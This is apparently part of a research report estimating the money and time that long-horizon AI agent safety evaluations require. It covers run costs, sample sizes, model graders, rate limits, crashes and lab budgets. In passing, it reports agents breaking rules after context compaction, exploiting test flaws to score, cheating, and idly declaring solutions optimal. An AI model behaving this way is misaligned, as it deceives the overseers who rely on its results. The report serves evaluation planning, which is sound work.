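| 4 | 4 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | $4,000 | $16,000 |

In a more extreme example from Gundlach and colleagues, prices fall tenfold but a small improvement at the frontier takes a hundred times as much computation, so the total cost rises tenfold.

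The value of f has to be based on the price per token. The 5-to-10-fold estimates from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of a whole result, which already reflects changes in the number of tokens, so using them as f would count those changes twice. Zhu's figure of a 40% fall gives an f of about 1.7, so the bill rises if the number of tokens grows by more than about 70% a year.

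Even 1.7 may be too high for a group that always wants the newest model. Zhu's figure adjusts for quality, but groups pay posted prices, and the average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. A group that moves from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra pays two and a half times as much per token, so f is 0.4. Its bill would fall only if Astra needed less than 40% as many tokens. Moving to a cheaper open-weight model would raise f, but the group would then be studying a different model.

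Researchers have more control over g. If the tasks that agents can do become four times longer in a year, and a group lengthens its experiments to match, AISI's fit suggests that g would be between about 2.6 and 4. But a group that wants to know whether agents still follow their instructions after 2,000 steps can run each new model for that many steps, so g stays close to 1 and the cost of a run depends mostly on the model's price. A group that studies how agents behave on the longest jobs companies give them has to lengthen its runs as those jobs get longer.

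## How many runs a study needs and what checking them costs

Many research groups could pay for one long run, but a study needs many runs. Researchers also have to check what happened in each one, and a careful check can cost more than the run itself.

### Why one run proves little

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's results vary when the setup stays the same. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

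Half of the combinations used a temperature of zero, which should make a model choose the most likely next token every time. Their results still varied, because the systems that run the models introduce small numerical differences. Two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one agent searched a single file for the code it had to change, while the other searched the whole directory. The first agent edited the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

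One combination solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. It solved the remaining 37% in some attempts but not others, so the result of a single run on those tasks depended on chance. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow. They did not test this, and their scaffolds never compacted the history.

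*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents 12 to 24 hours to improve on published machine-learning methods. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each of five tasks three times and beat the existing methods in only one of the 15 runs. In that run, it also beat the solution in the original paper, which the conference had singled out for distinction. Researchers who had done only that run would have greatly overestimated the agent.

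### From one run to a study

The cost of a study's runs is a simple product:

cost = models × conditions × repeats × cost per run

A study that tests three models under two conditions, such as with and without a regular reminder of the rules, and runs each combination 30 times needs 180 runs. The two MirrorCode runs described earlier cost $251 and $2,600. At those prices, 180 runs would cost about $45,000 or $468,000.

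The number of repeats should depend on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p₁ of runs under one condition and p₂ under the other. Each condition then needs about n runs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For rates of 10% and 30%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 60 runs per condition. With 30 per condition, the study would miss the difference about half the time.

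The table shows the cost of comparing two conditions for one model. The formula is approximate and becomes unreliable for very small samples.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition | Runs in total | At $251 a run | At $2,600 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 30% | about 20 | 40 | $10,000 | $104,000 |
| 10% and 30% | about 60 | 120 | $30,000 | $312,000 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 400 | $100,000 | $1.04 million |
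| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 4,600 | $1.15 million | $12 million |

The first row matches the rise in rule violations after compaction that *Governance Decay* reported, so a small study could detect an effect of that size. A study with just a handful of runs can detect only larger effects. Detecting a 10-point difference costs more than three times as much as detecting a 20-point difference.

Testing several models increases the number of runs each model needs, because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. A common correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With three models and two conditions per model, distinguishing a 10% rate from a 30% rate then takes about 79 runs per condition, or 474 in total. These would cost about $119,000 or $1.23 million, depending on the cost per run.

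Safety researchers often want to know whether an agent ever does something. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, n is 299, and those runs would cost about $75,000 or $777,000. Seeing the behaviour once is also weak evidence of how common it is. On average, 299 runs would contain three cases, and three cases are compatible with any rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

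The same formula gives an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs when no run has shown it. After 299 runs without the behaviour, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in no more than 1% of runs. After 30 such runs the limit is about 10%, and after one it is 95%.

Published benchmarks usually repeat each task only a few times. Epoch AI runs each of the 30 tasks on the MirrorCode leaderboard three times. It also runs models four times on each of a set of unsolved mathematics problems described in *About FrontierMath* (2026). A few repeats can be enough for an average over many tasks, but three runs of a single task have only a 27% chance of showing a behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs.

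### Why more steps don't replace more runs

The steps in a 1,000-step run are not 1,000 independent observations, because the agent chooses each step after reading the history of the earlier ones. If an agent decides at step 40 that a rule no longer applies and then breaks it 200 times, all 200 violations follow from one decision.

Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between observations in the same group. If a run has m steps, it is worth roughly this many independent observations:

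m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between steps is 0.1, a run of 1,000 steps has an effective sample size of about 10. Ten times as many steps would add almost nothing, because at that correlation the effective sample size can never exceed 10. A long run can show when a behaviour starts and how it develops, but researchers who want to know how often it occurs have to use the number of runs as their sample size.

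Sixty runs of one task show how an agent behaves on that task, but the task may be unusual. Running 15 tasks four times each supports a more general claim for the same token cost, but a group would have to build 14 more tasks.

METR's revision of its time-horizon tests shows how much adding tasks can narrow confidence intervals. The revision expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, though METR still considers its intervals very wide.

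### What large evaluations have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, is one of the best-documented examples of evaluation costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs, which tested nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service and cost about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a total of about $46,000 because the leaderboard had grown by then.

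Even this budget covered only one attempt per task for most combinations of model and scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues also did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, yet their scores differed by only two percentage points.

In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of evaluation results, argues that a statistically credible version of the leaderboard would need eight attempts at each task. The coalition estimated the cost at about $320,000 by multiplying $40,000 by eight, but nobody has spent that amount.

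In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent, tokens cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in total. A second model, o3-mini, grades the work against 8,316 criteria for another $1,320. One evaluation costs about $9,500, including the hardware on which the agent runs its experiments.

The table separates the reported and measured figures from those that the coalition calculated.

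| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 21,730 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Reported by Kapoor and colleagues; 2025 prices and models that are now outdated |
| $320,000 | The same tests with eight attempts at each task | The coalition's extrapolation from the $40,000 |
| $9,500 | One agent's attempt at all 20 PaperBench papers | The coalition's sum of costs per paper; o1 and o3-mini are both outdated |
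| Over $75,000 | Eight PaperBench evaluations of one agent | The coalition's extrapolation from the $9,500 |
| 100 to 200 times less computation | Smaller versions of tests in which a model only answers prompts | Measured on a Stanford test suite from 2022 |
| 2 to 3.5 times fewer tasks | Smaller versions of agent benchmarks | The coalition's rounding of Ndzomga's measurements |

Prices and token use have changed since these tests, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to what the tests would cost now. The factor of eight is more likely to still apply, because a repeated run costs about as much as the first at any price.

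The runs in both examples are also much shorter than the ones this report is mainly about. The leaderboard's runs cost $1.84 each on average. At $251 each, the same number of runs would cost $5.5 million. A budget of $40,000 would pay for 159 runs at that price, or only 15 of the 19-day runs.

The last two rows of the table cover attempts to save money by dropping tasks. On benchmarks where models only answer prompts, a small sample of the questions often ranks models in nearly the same order as the full test. Agent benchmarks already have fewer tasks, and each task requires a full agent run.

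Ndzomga kept only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, since tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails are little help in telling which agent is better. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The same cut would save $141,000 to $224,000 on the $320,000 study if all tasks cost about the same.

The smaller sets preserve rankings better than scores. In a test on scaffolds not used to choose the tasks, the best selection method put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but accounted for only about 65% of the variation in their full scores. That may be enough for a leaderboard, but a safety researcher who wants to know whether a violation occurs in 2% or 10% of runs needs the rate. The tasks that Ndzomga's rule removes could also be the ones that provoke the violation. Dropping tasks also can't help a study built around one very long task.

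### Repeated attempts at open problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a more recent example with longer runs. It tested agents on 68 unsolved mathematics problems, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. In the official test, each of five models had one attempt per problem and could use up to $300 and 72 hours. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

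The researchers then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, and the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. The table lists the successful attempts.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
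| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

The successful attempts cost about $4,600 together, roughly 2% of the total, and nearly all the other money went on attempts that did not produce a proof. A group that set its budget from the cost of a typical success would have run out of money almost immediately.

Repeated attempts also showed differences that the official test could not. Astra solved problem 74 every time, but the cost varied nearly sixfold. It solved problem 548 in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt could easily have suggested that Astra couldn't solve it. These extra attempts varied in budget and setup, so the success rates are only rough estimates.

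Astra also failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems, with two to five attempts at each. For a problem with three failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%. With so many failures overall, the rate is unlikely to be that high for many of the problems, but we can't tell from the data which ones are exceptions. By late October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, including solutions from outside Epoch AI.

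### The cost of finding out what happened

Lean makes the proofs easy to check. First Proof, a similar mathematics project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, accepted proofs in ordinary language and needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions. Two or three referees read each submission, and the organisers would have to repeat the work for every new AI system. Many safety questions also need human reviewers. A program can check whether an agent deleted a file, but someone has to read the transcript to judge whether the agent had abandoned its goal.

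Reading a long transcript can cost more than the run that produced it. If the history of a 14-hour, $251 run grew as in the earlier worked example with caching, its transcript would contain about 4.4 million tokens, or roughly 3.3 million words, counting each piece of text once. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 220 hours to read it. At $50 an hour, that would cost $11,000, or 44 times as much as the run. People can skim program output, but even a tenth of the reading time would cost more than the run.

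Researchers therefore use models as graders. At $4 per million tokens, having a model read the same transcript once would cost about $18, or $3,200 for a study of 180 runs. The transcript would not fit in one context window, so the grader would have to read it in parts and might miss a gradual change that spans several parts. Graders can cost much more. In PaperBench, using o1 as the grader instead of o3-mini would raise the grading cost from $66 to about $830 per paper, twice the cost of the agent's own tokens.

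Researchers have to test the grader too. Kapoor and colleagues used a model to look for rule violations, shortcuts and other behaviour in 1,634 transcripts, then read a sample of those it flagged. Reading flagged transcripts shows how many flags are false alarms, but someone also has to read unflagged ones to find out how many cases the grader missed. Garikaparthi and colleagues planted known forms of cheating in their runs and revised their grader's instructions until it caught them.

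False alarms can create a lot of work when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of clean transcripts. In 299 runs with a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, the grader would flag about 18 transcripts, and people would have to check them all to find the two or three real cases among them.

Grading errors also increase the number of runs a study needs. With the same grader, true rates of 10% and 30% would appear as 13.5% and 30.5%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 17, so each condition needs about 90 runs instead of 60. At $2,600 a run, the 60 extra runs across both conditions would cost $156,000. For the most expensive runs, it can be cheaper to pay people to check the grades than to add runs.

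### Runs that don't count

Researchers sometimes discover only after paying for a run that it is unusable. Kapoor and colleagues tested a scaffold from the official software for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When they analyzed the transcripts of the completed runs, they found that the scaffold's instructions contained examples from the test, and they had to exclude all of the scaffold's results.

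Other faults affect individual runs. On three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents ran into at least one technical obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The EvalEval Coalition misreports this as 40% of all runs. Not every obstacle causes a failure, but researchers who ignore these obstacles may blame the agent for a fault in its environment.

If a fraction q of runs is unusable, a study that needs n usable runs has to start about n / (1 − q). With a 10% loss, 60 usable runs per condition require 67 attempts. For two conditions, the 14 extra runs cost about $3,500 at $251 each or $36,400 at $2,600 each. If long runs crash more often than short ones, the completed runs will be shorter than usual even after the lost ones are replaced, and behaviour that appears late will seem rarer than it is.

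A mistake in the setup can also change what a run measures. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran their official test, so their software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. The researchers corrected the scores and did not count one solution that had cost $405.

Their figure of roughly $20,000 for Astra's official run is consistent with a cost of $300 for each failed attempt. Using the amounts actually spent, the total would be about $37,000. The agent also saw the wrong figures for its remaining budget, which may have changed how it paced its work. They accepted this because they would otherwise have had to discard the run. The same mistake could have ruined a study of whether agents cut corners when money is short.

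Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers had replaced a model with a different version under the same name, without notice. If a group runs one condition in March and the other in April, such a change could be mistaken for an effect of the condition. Alternating between the conditions prevents this, although the results may then describe a mixture of two models.

### What a human comparison costs

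To compare an agent with a person, researchers have to pay people to do the same task, which is the most expensive part of some studies. Epoch AI estimates that rebuilding gotree would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At $120 an hour and 40 hours a week, one human attempt would cost between $9,600 and $81,600, compared with $251 for Opus 4.7's attempt. A single human attempt would also be weak evidence about people in general, because people vary too.

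Even well-funded evaluators often rely on estimates for this reason. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If three people spent just eight hours each on every one of the other 26 tasks, the wages alone would be about $75,000 at the same rate. Many of the tasks would take longer, and some attempts would fail.

Safety researchers need human data if they want to claim that agents forget instructions more often than people do, or that an agent's failure came after the equivalent of a week of human work. They can test whether a reminder reduces rule-breaking without human data, by comparing runs with and without the reminder.

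## Why a study takes days or weeks: run duration, rate limits and restarts

A bigger budget does little to shorten a long run, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Separate runs can go in parallel, but providers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute and how much the customer can spend per month. When something breaks, researchers have to repeat part of the study.

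### Where the time goes in a run

The wall-clock time of a run is a sum of several parts:

run time = steps × (model time + tool time) + waiting + queueing + time lost to failures

Model time is how long the provider's computers take to produce a reply, and tool time is how long the agent's commands and experiments take to run. Both are averages per step. Waiting is the time until an outside event happens, such as a reply from a person. Queueing is the time until a shared computer becomes free.

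The agent in the earlier worked example uses 100 million tokens in about 910 steps. If the model takes 10 seconds per step and the tools take 20, the run lasts 7.6 hours. A model twice as fast would save about an hour and a quarter, and even with an instant model the tools would still take five hours. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a fast mode for some models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but it can only reduce the time the model takes.

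When an agent trains other models, tool time and queueing can take up nearly the whole run. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single agent redesigned an image-recognition model, proposing, running and recording roughly a hundred experiments on a shared computing cluster over about ten weeks. Training and waiting in the cluster's queue took about 90% of that time. The agent's own activity took about a week, so a language model that responded instantly would have shortened the project from about ten weeks to nine.

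Half of the substantial training runs took 2.5 hours or less, but the longest took about six days. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent ran one job at a time on one or two GPUs, so training must have taken at least 1,200 hours, or 50 days. That leaves at most about two weeks for queueing. Still, queueing was often the longest part of a typical experiment.

Safdar and Saadeldin could have saved time by running several experiments at once, but they wanted to see the effect of each change separately. Their agent ended its turn after submitting a job, so it used no tokens while it waited. They estimate it used tens of millions of tokens in total. At $4 per million without caching, 50 million tokens would cost $200, so even a ten-week study can have a small token bill.

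Extra hardware helps when one step can start several independent jobs. In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) used a group of agents to study how the surface of a copper-zinc catalyst changes during a reaction. Their simulations took about 970 GPU-hours, or 40 days on a single GPU. With about ten GPUs running up to 16 simulations at once, the main simulations took about five days of a project that lasted about two weeks.

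People can hold up a run too. The agents in the catalyst study needed human approval at nine points. If each approval had taken eight hours, the agents would have waited three days in total. A simulated environment such as Vending-Bench can avoid some of this waiting because its clock can jump ahead.

### Splitting one run among several agents

Some projects divide the work among agents running in parallel. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent assigns experiments and others carry them out. Going from 1 worker agent to 15 reduced the elapsed time by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3, about half the ideal 15-fold reduction.

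A standard formula called Amdahl's law describes this kind of limit. If a share s of the work cannot be split and k workers divide the rest equally, then:

speed-up = 1 / [s + (1 − s)/k]

With 15 workers, a speed-up of 6.6 to 7.3 implies that s is about 7.5% to 9%. At that share, even an unlimited number of workers would make the project only 11 to 13 times as fast. This estimate is rough, because uneven workloads or competition for the same machines could also explain why the speed-up falls short of 15.

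The faster version may also be a different experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' system, agents start each assignment with a fresh context, and the software passes them only selected results from earlier work. A researcher studying how 900 steps of accumulated history affect one agent cannot split those steps among 15 agents.

### The shortest possible study

Suppose a group can run as many agents in parallel as its provider allows. The study then lasts at least as long as the larger of two numbers:

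study time ≥ max(L, C/R)

Here L is the length of the longest run, C is the total number of tokens that count towards the provider's rate limit, and R is that limit in tokens per minute.

For example, 180 runs of 100 million tokens use 18 billion tokens. If all of these count toward a rate limit of 2 million tokens per minute, the study takes at least 9,000 minutes, or 6.25 days. At 200,000 tokens per minute, it takes at least 62.5 days. If each run takes 7.6 hours, the rate limit determines the length of the study in both cases.

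With a high enough limit, L determines how long the study takes. If 180 runs each lasted 14 hours, like the MirrorCode run on gotree, they would take 105 days one after another but only 14 hours in parallel. With 19-day runs, the same study would take more than nine years one after another and 19 days in parallel. Running them in parallel uses the same number of tokens, but the group needs enough computers to host all the agents' workspaces at once.

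The slowest run can take much longer than a typical one. GPT-6 Astra's six successful attempts at Erdős problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, so a study that needed all six would have lasted 19 hours even with no rate limit.

### Which tokens count

C can be much smaller than the number of tokens in the transcript's billing record, because some providers don't count cached text toward the rate limit. Anthropic has separate limits for input and output. Its input limit counts new input and text written to the cache, but not text that the model reads from the cache.

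In the worked example, 99% of the input comes from the cache, so a run of 100 million tokens counts as only about 950,000 input tokens and 360,000 output tokens toward the rate limits. Anthropic publishes three sets of limits, which appear to match its three standard customer tiers. The lowest set limits Opus 5.5 to 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. At those rates, the input for all 180 runs needs about 1.4 hours and the output about 2.7 hours. Both are shorter than the 7.6 hours that one run takes, so the study's minimum length falls from 6.25 days to 7.6 hours.

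The number of agents that can run at once changes just as much, depending on whether cached input counts toward the rate limit. At 30 seconds per step, one agent in the example uses an average of about 220,000 tokens per minute. If all of those tokens count, a limit of 2 million per minute supports nine agents, and a limit of 200,000 can't keep one running at full speed. If cached input doesn't count, Anthropic's lowest limits for Opus 5.5 could support about 500 agents.

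This advantage disappears if a five-minute cache expires between steps, as in the earlier example with 20-minute tools. The agent's whole history then counts toward the rate limit at every step, and the minimum is again 6.25 days. The tools would take longer than that, though, because 910 steps of 20 minutes each last more than 12 days.

OpenAI's *Rate limits* does not mention cached tokens, but it says that OpenAI estimates a request's size partly from its number of characters, which suggests that cached text counts toward the limit. Anthropic claims that many providers' limits might include cached tokens, but it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Researchers can check this with a short test on their own account, since OpenAI's replies can report how much of the limit remains.

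Rate limits differ between models. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest Fable model, has a quarter to two-fifths of Opus 5.5's limits, depending on the tier. Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share one limit, so a group that compares all four at once has to split it. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each have their own.

Limits have also risen over time. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, reported that OpenAI's limit for GPT-5 ranged from 500,000 tokens per minute in the lowest paid tier to 40 million in the highest. If all tokens counted toward the limit, the 180-run study would take at least 25 days at the lower limit and 7.5 hours at the higher one. Anthropic's top standard tier then allowed 2 million input tokens per minute, and most of its current models have that limit in the lowest set of limits.

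### Spending caps and how customers move up

At about 52 cents per million tokens, the 180-run study costs about $9,300. Many accounts can't spend that much in a month, whatever their rate limit. The table shows the standard tiers for Anthropic in December 2026, OpenAI in September 2026 and Google in July 2026. The last column shows how many calendar months it would take a customer to spend $9,300 while staying in that tier.

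| Provider and tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly spending cap | Months needed for $9,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 19 |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 | 10 |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 | 1 |
| OpenAI Tier 1 | $5 paid | $100 | 93 |
| OpenAI Tier 2 | $50 paid | $500 | 19 |
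| OpenAI Tier 3 | $100 paid | $1,000 | 10 |
| OpenAI Tier 4 | $250 paid | $5,000 | 2 |
| OpenAI Tier 5 | $1,000 paid | $200,000 | 1 |
| Google Tier 1 | Active billing account | $250 | 38 |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days after first payment | $2,000 | 5 |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days after first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | 1 |

Few customers would stay in a low tier for that long, because all three companies move them up automatically. But a group has to reach the top standard tier before it can finish this study within a month. OpenAI requires $1,000 in payments for that tier, about a ninth of the study's cost. Google also requires a 30-day wait after the first successful payment, so a new customer could wait a month to start the study, even though its runs take less than a day.

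Anthropic may place new organisations in an Evaluation tier, with limits below the standard ones, until they build up a history. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, customers can request higher limits in their account settings once they use at least half of their current ones. A group planning its first large study may not meet that condition, but it can ask support staff for an increase. Customers who need more than the Scale tier allows have to negotiate.

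Research groups at a large institution may share these limits, so one group's large experiment could stop another's. Anthropic applies its limits to the whole organisation, and laboratories that use one university account therefore draw on the same allowance. Google sets rate limits for each project, but its monthly cap applies to the entire billing account, according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

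The caps can also interrupt a run. When an organisation reaches its cap, Anthropic pauses its access until the first day of the next month, unless the organisation gets a higher limit sooner. A scaffold that keeps retrying gets the same error each time. Two runs at the price of the $251 gotree run would cost $502, so a Start-tier customer would lose access just before the second finished.

Starting too many runs at once can also cause errors. Anthropic limits how fast a customer's use can grow, and cached text doesn't count towards this limit either. If 180 agents start together with 10,000-token prompts, they send 1.8 million new tokens within seconds. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute to increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million takes about two and a half hours. Google limits spending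 in any 10-minute period, and in July 2026 the limit was $10 in Tier 1 and $200 in Tier 3. Staggering the starts avoids most of these errors and adds little time to a study that lasts days.

Published rate limits also don't guarantee capacity. Google warns that actual capacity may vary, and OpenAI can reject requests when a model is overloaded, even if the customer is within its limits.

### Why batch discounts suit agents poorly

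Batch processing has separate limits and, at Anthropic and OpenAI, costs half as much. Anthropic allows between 200,000 and 500,000 batch requests in its queue, depending on the tier. OpenAI and Google limit the number of tokens in the queue. Google's limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 5 million tokens in Tier 1, 500 million in Tier 2 and 1 billion in Tier 3.

A queue of that size helps only if many requests are ready to submit at once. An agent's steps depend on each other, so each run can have only one request in the queue at a time. OpenAI also offers background requests with completion windows of 2 or 8 hours, which share the batch limit. A 910-step run would have to go through the queue 910 times, which would take 76 days if every reply took the full two hours and about ten months if every reply took eight, though replies may come sooner.

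Waiting for batched requests can also cancel the saving from the batch discount. In the worked example, the first 200 steps cost $89 without caching and about $11 with it. If the cache expires while each request waits, the discount reduces the $89 to about $45, which is still four times the cost of running the agent normally with caching.

A group could advance all 180 runs together by putting one step from each into every batch, but the study would still need about 910 rounds.

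Batches work much better for grading, because a model can read the transcripts of finished runs in any order. Having a model read all 180 transcripts of the kind described earlier would cost about $1,600 at the batch price instead of $3,200. They contain about 790 million tokens, which would all fit in Google's Tier 3 queue at once if the group used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

### Restarts, repairs and checks

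An evaluation can take much longer than the runs themselves. METR starts six independent runs per task in its time-horizon tests, about 1,000 in total. In theory these runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Some of that time comes before the main runs. METR has to get access to the model, learn how it behaves, and choose and adjust a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. For open-weight models, it also has to find a company that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep METR's private test data. During the main runs, METR may have to restart runs if the software that manages the tasks breaks or a task needs repair.

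After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it got any of its scores by exploiting a flaw in the test. Programs and people flag suspicious runs, which several reviewers then examine. If the runs take one day of a 7-to-14-day evaluation, doubling the provider's rate limit would save METR at most half a day.

Crashes become a bigger problem as runs get longer. Suppose they happen at random, on average once every M days of running, and the researchers have to start again from the beginning after each one. For a run of L days:

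chance of finishing without a crash = e^(−L/M)

expected time to get one complete run = M × (e^(L/M) − 1)

If a crash happens once every 30 days on average and forces the run to start over, a 14-hour run has a 98% chance of finishing without a crash, and its expected time is barely more than 14 hours. A 19-day run has only a 53% chance, and its expected time is about 26 days. With a crash every 10 days on average, the 19-day run would have only a 15% chance and would take 57 days on average to complete.

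Rare crashes can still delay a study with many runs. Out of 180 runs lasting 14 hours each, three or four would crash at the lower rate. If one crashed in its final hour, its replacement would finish about 28 hours after the study began. The extra run would add about 0.6% to the study's token cost and nearly double its duration.

Checkpoints are saved copies of a run from which it can resume, so less work is lost when a run is interrupted. Zhang and colleagues' software saves the full state of a research project, which also lets them continue the same project under different conditions and compare the results.

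For many agents, a checkpoint has to include the agent's files and running programs as well as its message history. Restoring a checkpoint can't undo actions outside the test environment, so if the agent sent an email after the last checkpoint, it may send it again after the restart. The resumed run also may not continue as the original would have, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that even identical setups soon diverge. Researchers should record which runs they resumed and check whether those runs behave differently from the uninterrupted ones.

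A checkpoint can fail too. In the catalyst study, a simulation was interrupted while saving its progress, which left an incomplete file. Each time the simulation restarted, it failed to read the file and began again. Fei and colleagues note that a basic check would have missed this because the processor still looked busy. The system traced the fault and restarted the simulation from an intact part of the checkpoint.

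Agents can also stop working while a run continues. In one test of another research system, Zhang and colleagues saw the last improvement after 231 million tokens, but the run went on to 1 billion. In 98% of the run's last 1,500 sessions, the agents called no tools and kept declaring their solutions optimal. Restarting the agents didn't help because they resumed the conversation in which they had decided to stop. A time or token limit would not reveal this, so researchers have to monitor what the agents do as well as whether they are running.

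Monitoring takes staff time. Safdar and Saadeldin spent one to two hours a day on it during the active parts of their ten-week project. They found, for example, that the agent sometimes mistook a queued job for a running one and drew false conclusions from it. The provider's token limit also interrupted long sessions until they reduced how much text the agent reread each turn. That fix was sensible for an image recognition project, but it would have changed what was being measured in a study of how agents forget instructions.

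### When the model changes before the study ends

A provider can replace a model without notice during a long study, as Kapoor and colleagues found. A snapshot protects against this by fixing a particular version of the model. OpenAI offers snapshots to keep performance and behaviour consistent, but for GPT-6 Astra it lists only one, with no date in its name. Researchers can repeat a few short tests throughout the study to check for changes, but these could miss a difference that appears only after hundreds of steps.

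Providers also withdraw older models. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its time-horizon results in December 2025. By December 2026, Anthropic had marked it as deprecated, meaning it planned to retire the model. Once a model is gone, researchers can't replace a faulty run, add repeats at a reviewer's request, or let another group check the finding, so it makes sense to do any runs they might need before then.

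Newer models can make a result out of date even sooner. In the year after METR added Opus 4.5, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, about one every ten weeks. At that rate, Anthropic would, on average, release a new Opus model before a project as long as Safdar and Saadeldin's finished. Switching to the new model halfway through would mix two models in one set of results, while starting again would take another ten weeks.

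Even specialist evaluators can't keep up with every release. In early September 2026, METR still listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon estimate. METR says its capacity is limited and it prioritizes evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

How much a delay matters depends on the research question. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the answer before the release, and a result for the previous model may be of little use. A finding that compaction removes safety instructions can stay relevant for longer, because newer agents also use compaction. But researchers would have to test a newer model to learn whether the effect is still as large, and that test would take at least as long as its longest run.

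## What academic and nonprofit groups can spend

Budgets for model use vary so widely outside the frontier laboratories that a study one group can't afford can be a small expense for another. A doctoral student may have $1,000 in free credit, while METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

A $500 pilot covers about 44 runs of the 200-step worked example with caching, or one run like the gotree rebuild with almost enough left for a second. The 180-run comparison described earlier would cost $45,000 at the price of the gotree run, or $468,000 at the price of the 19-day run.

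### Budgets from a student to a large evaluator

A doctoral student with no grant and a single award of $1,000 in free credit can pay for three gotree runs. If a behaviour appears in none of them, it could still occur in as many as 63% of runs. The same money pays for about 88 runs of the 200-step example, and if the behaviour appears in none of those, the upper limit falls to about 3%. The student can therefore do useful work on behaviour that appears within a few hundred steps, but can do little more than try out a longer experiment.

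A university laboratory has more money but has already committed most of it. Suppose it has a three-year grant of $600,000 and spends 90% on students, staff and university overheads. The remaining $60,000 has to cover all its model use, and the $45,000 comparison would take three-quarters of that. The $468,000 comparison would take 78% of the entire grant.

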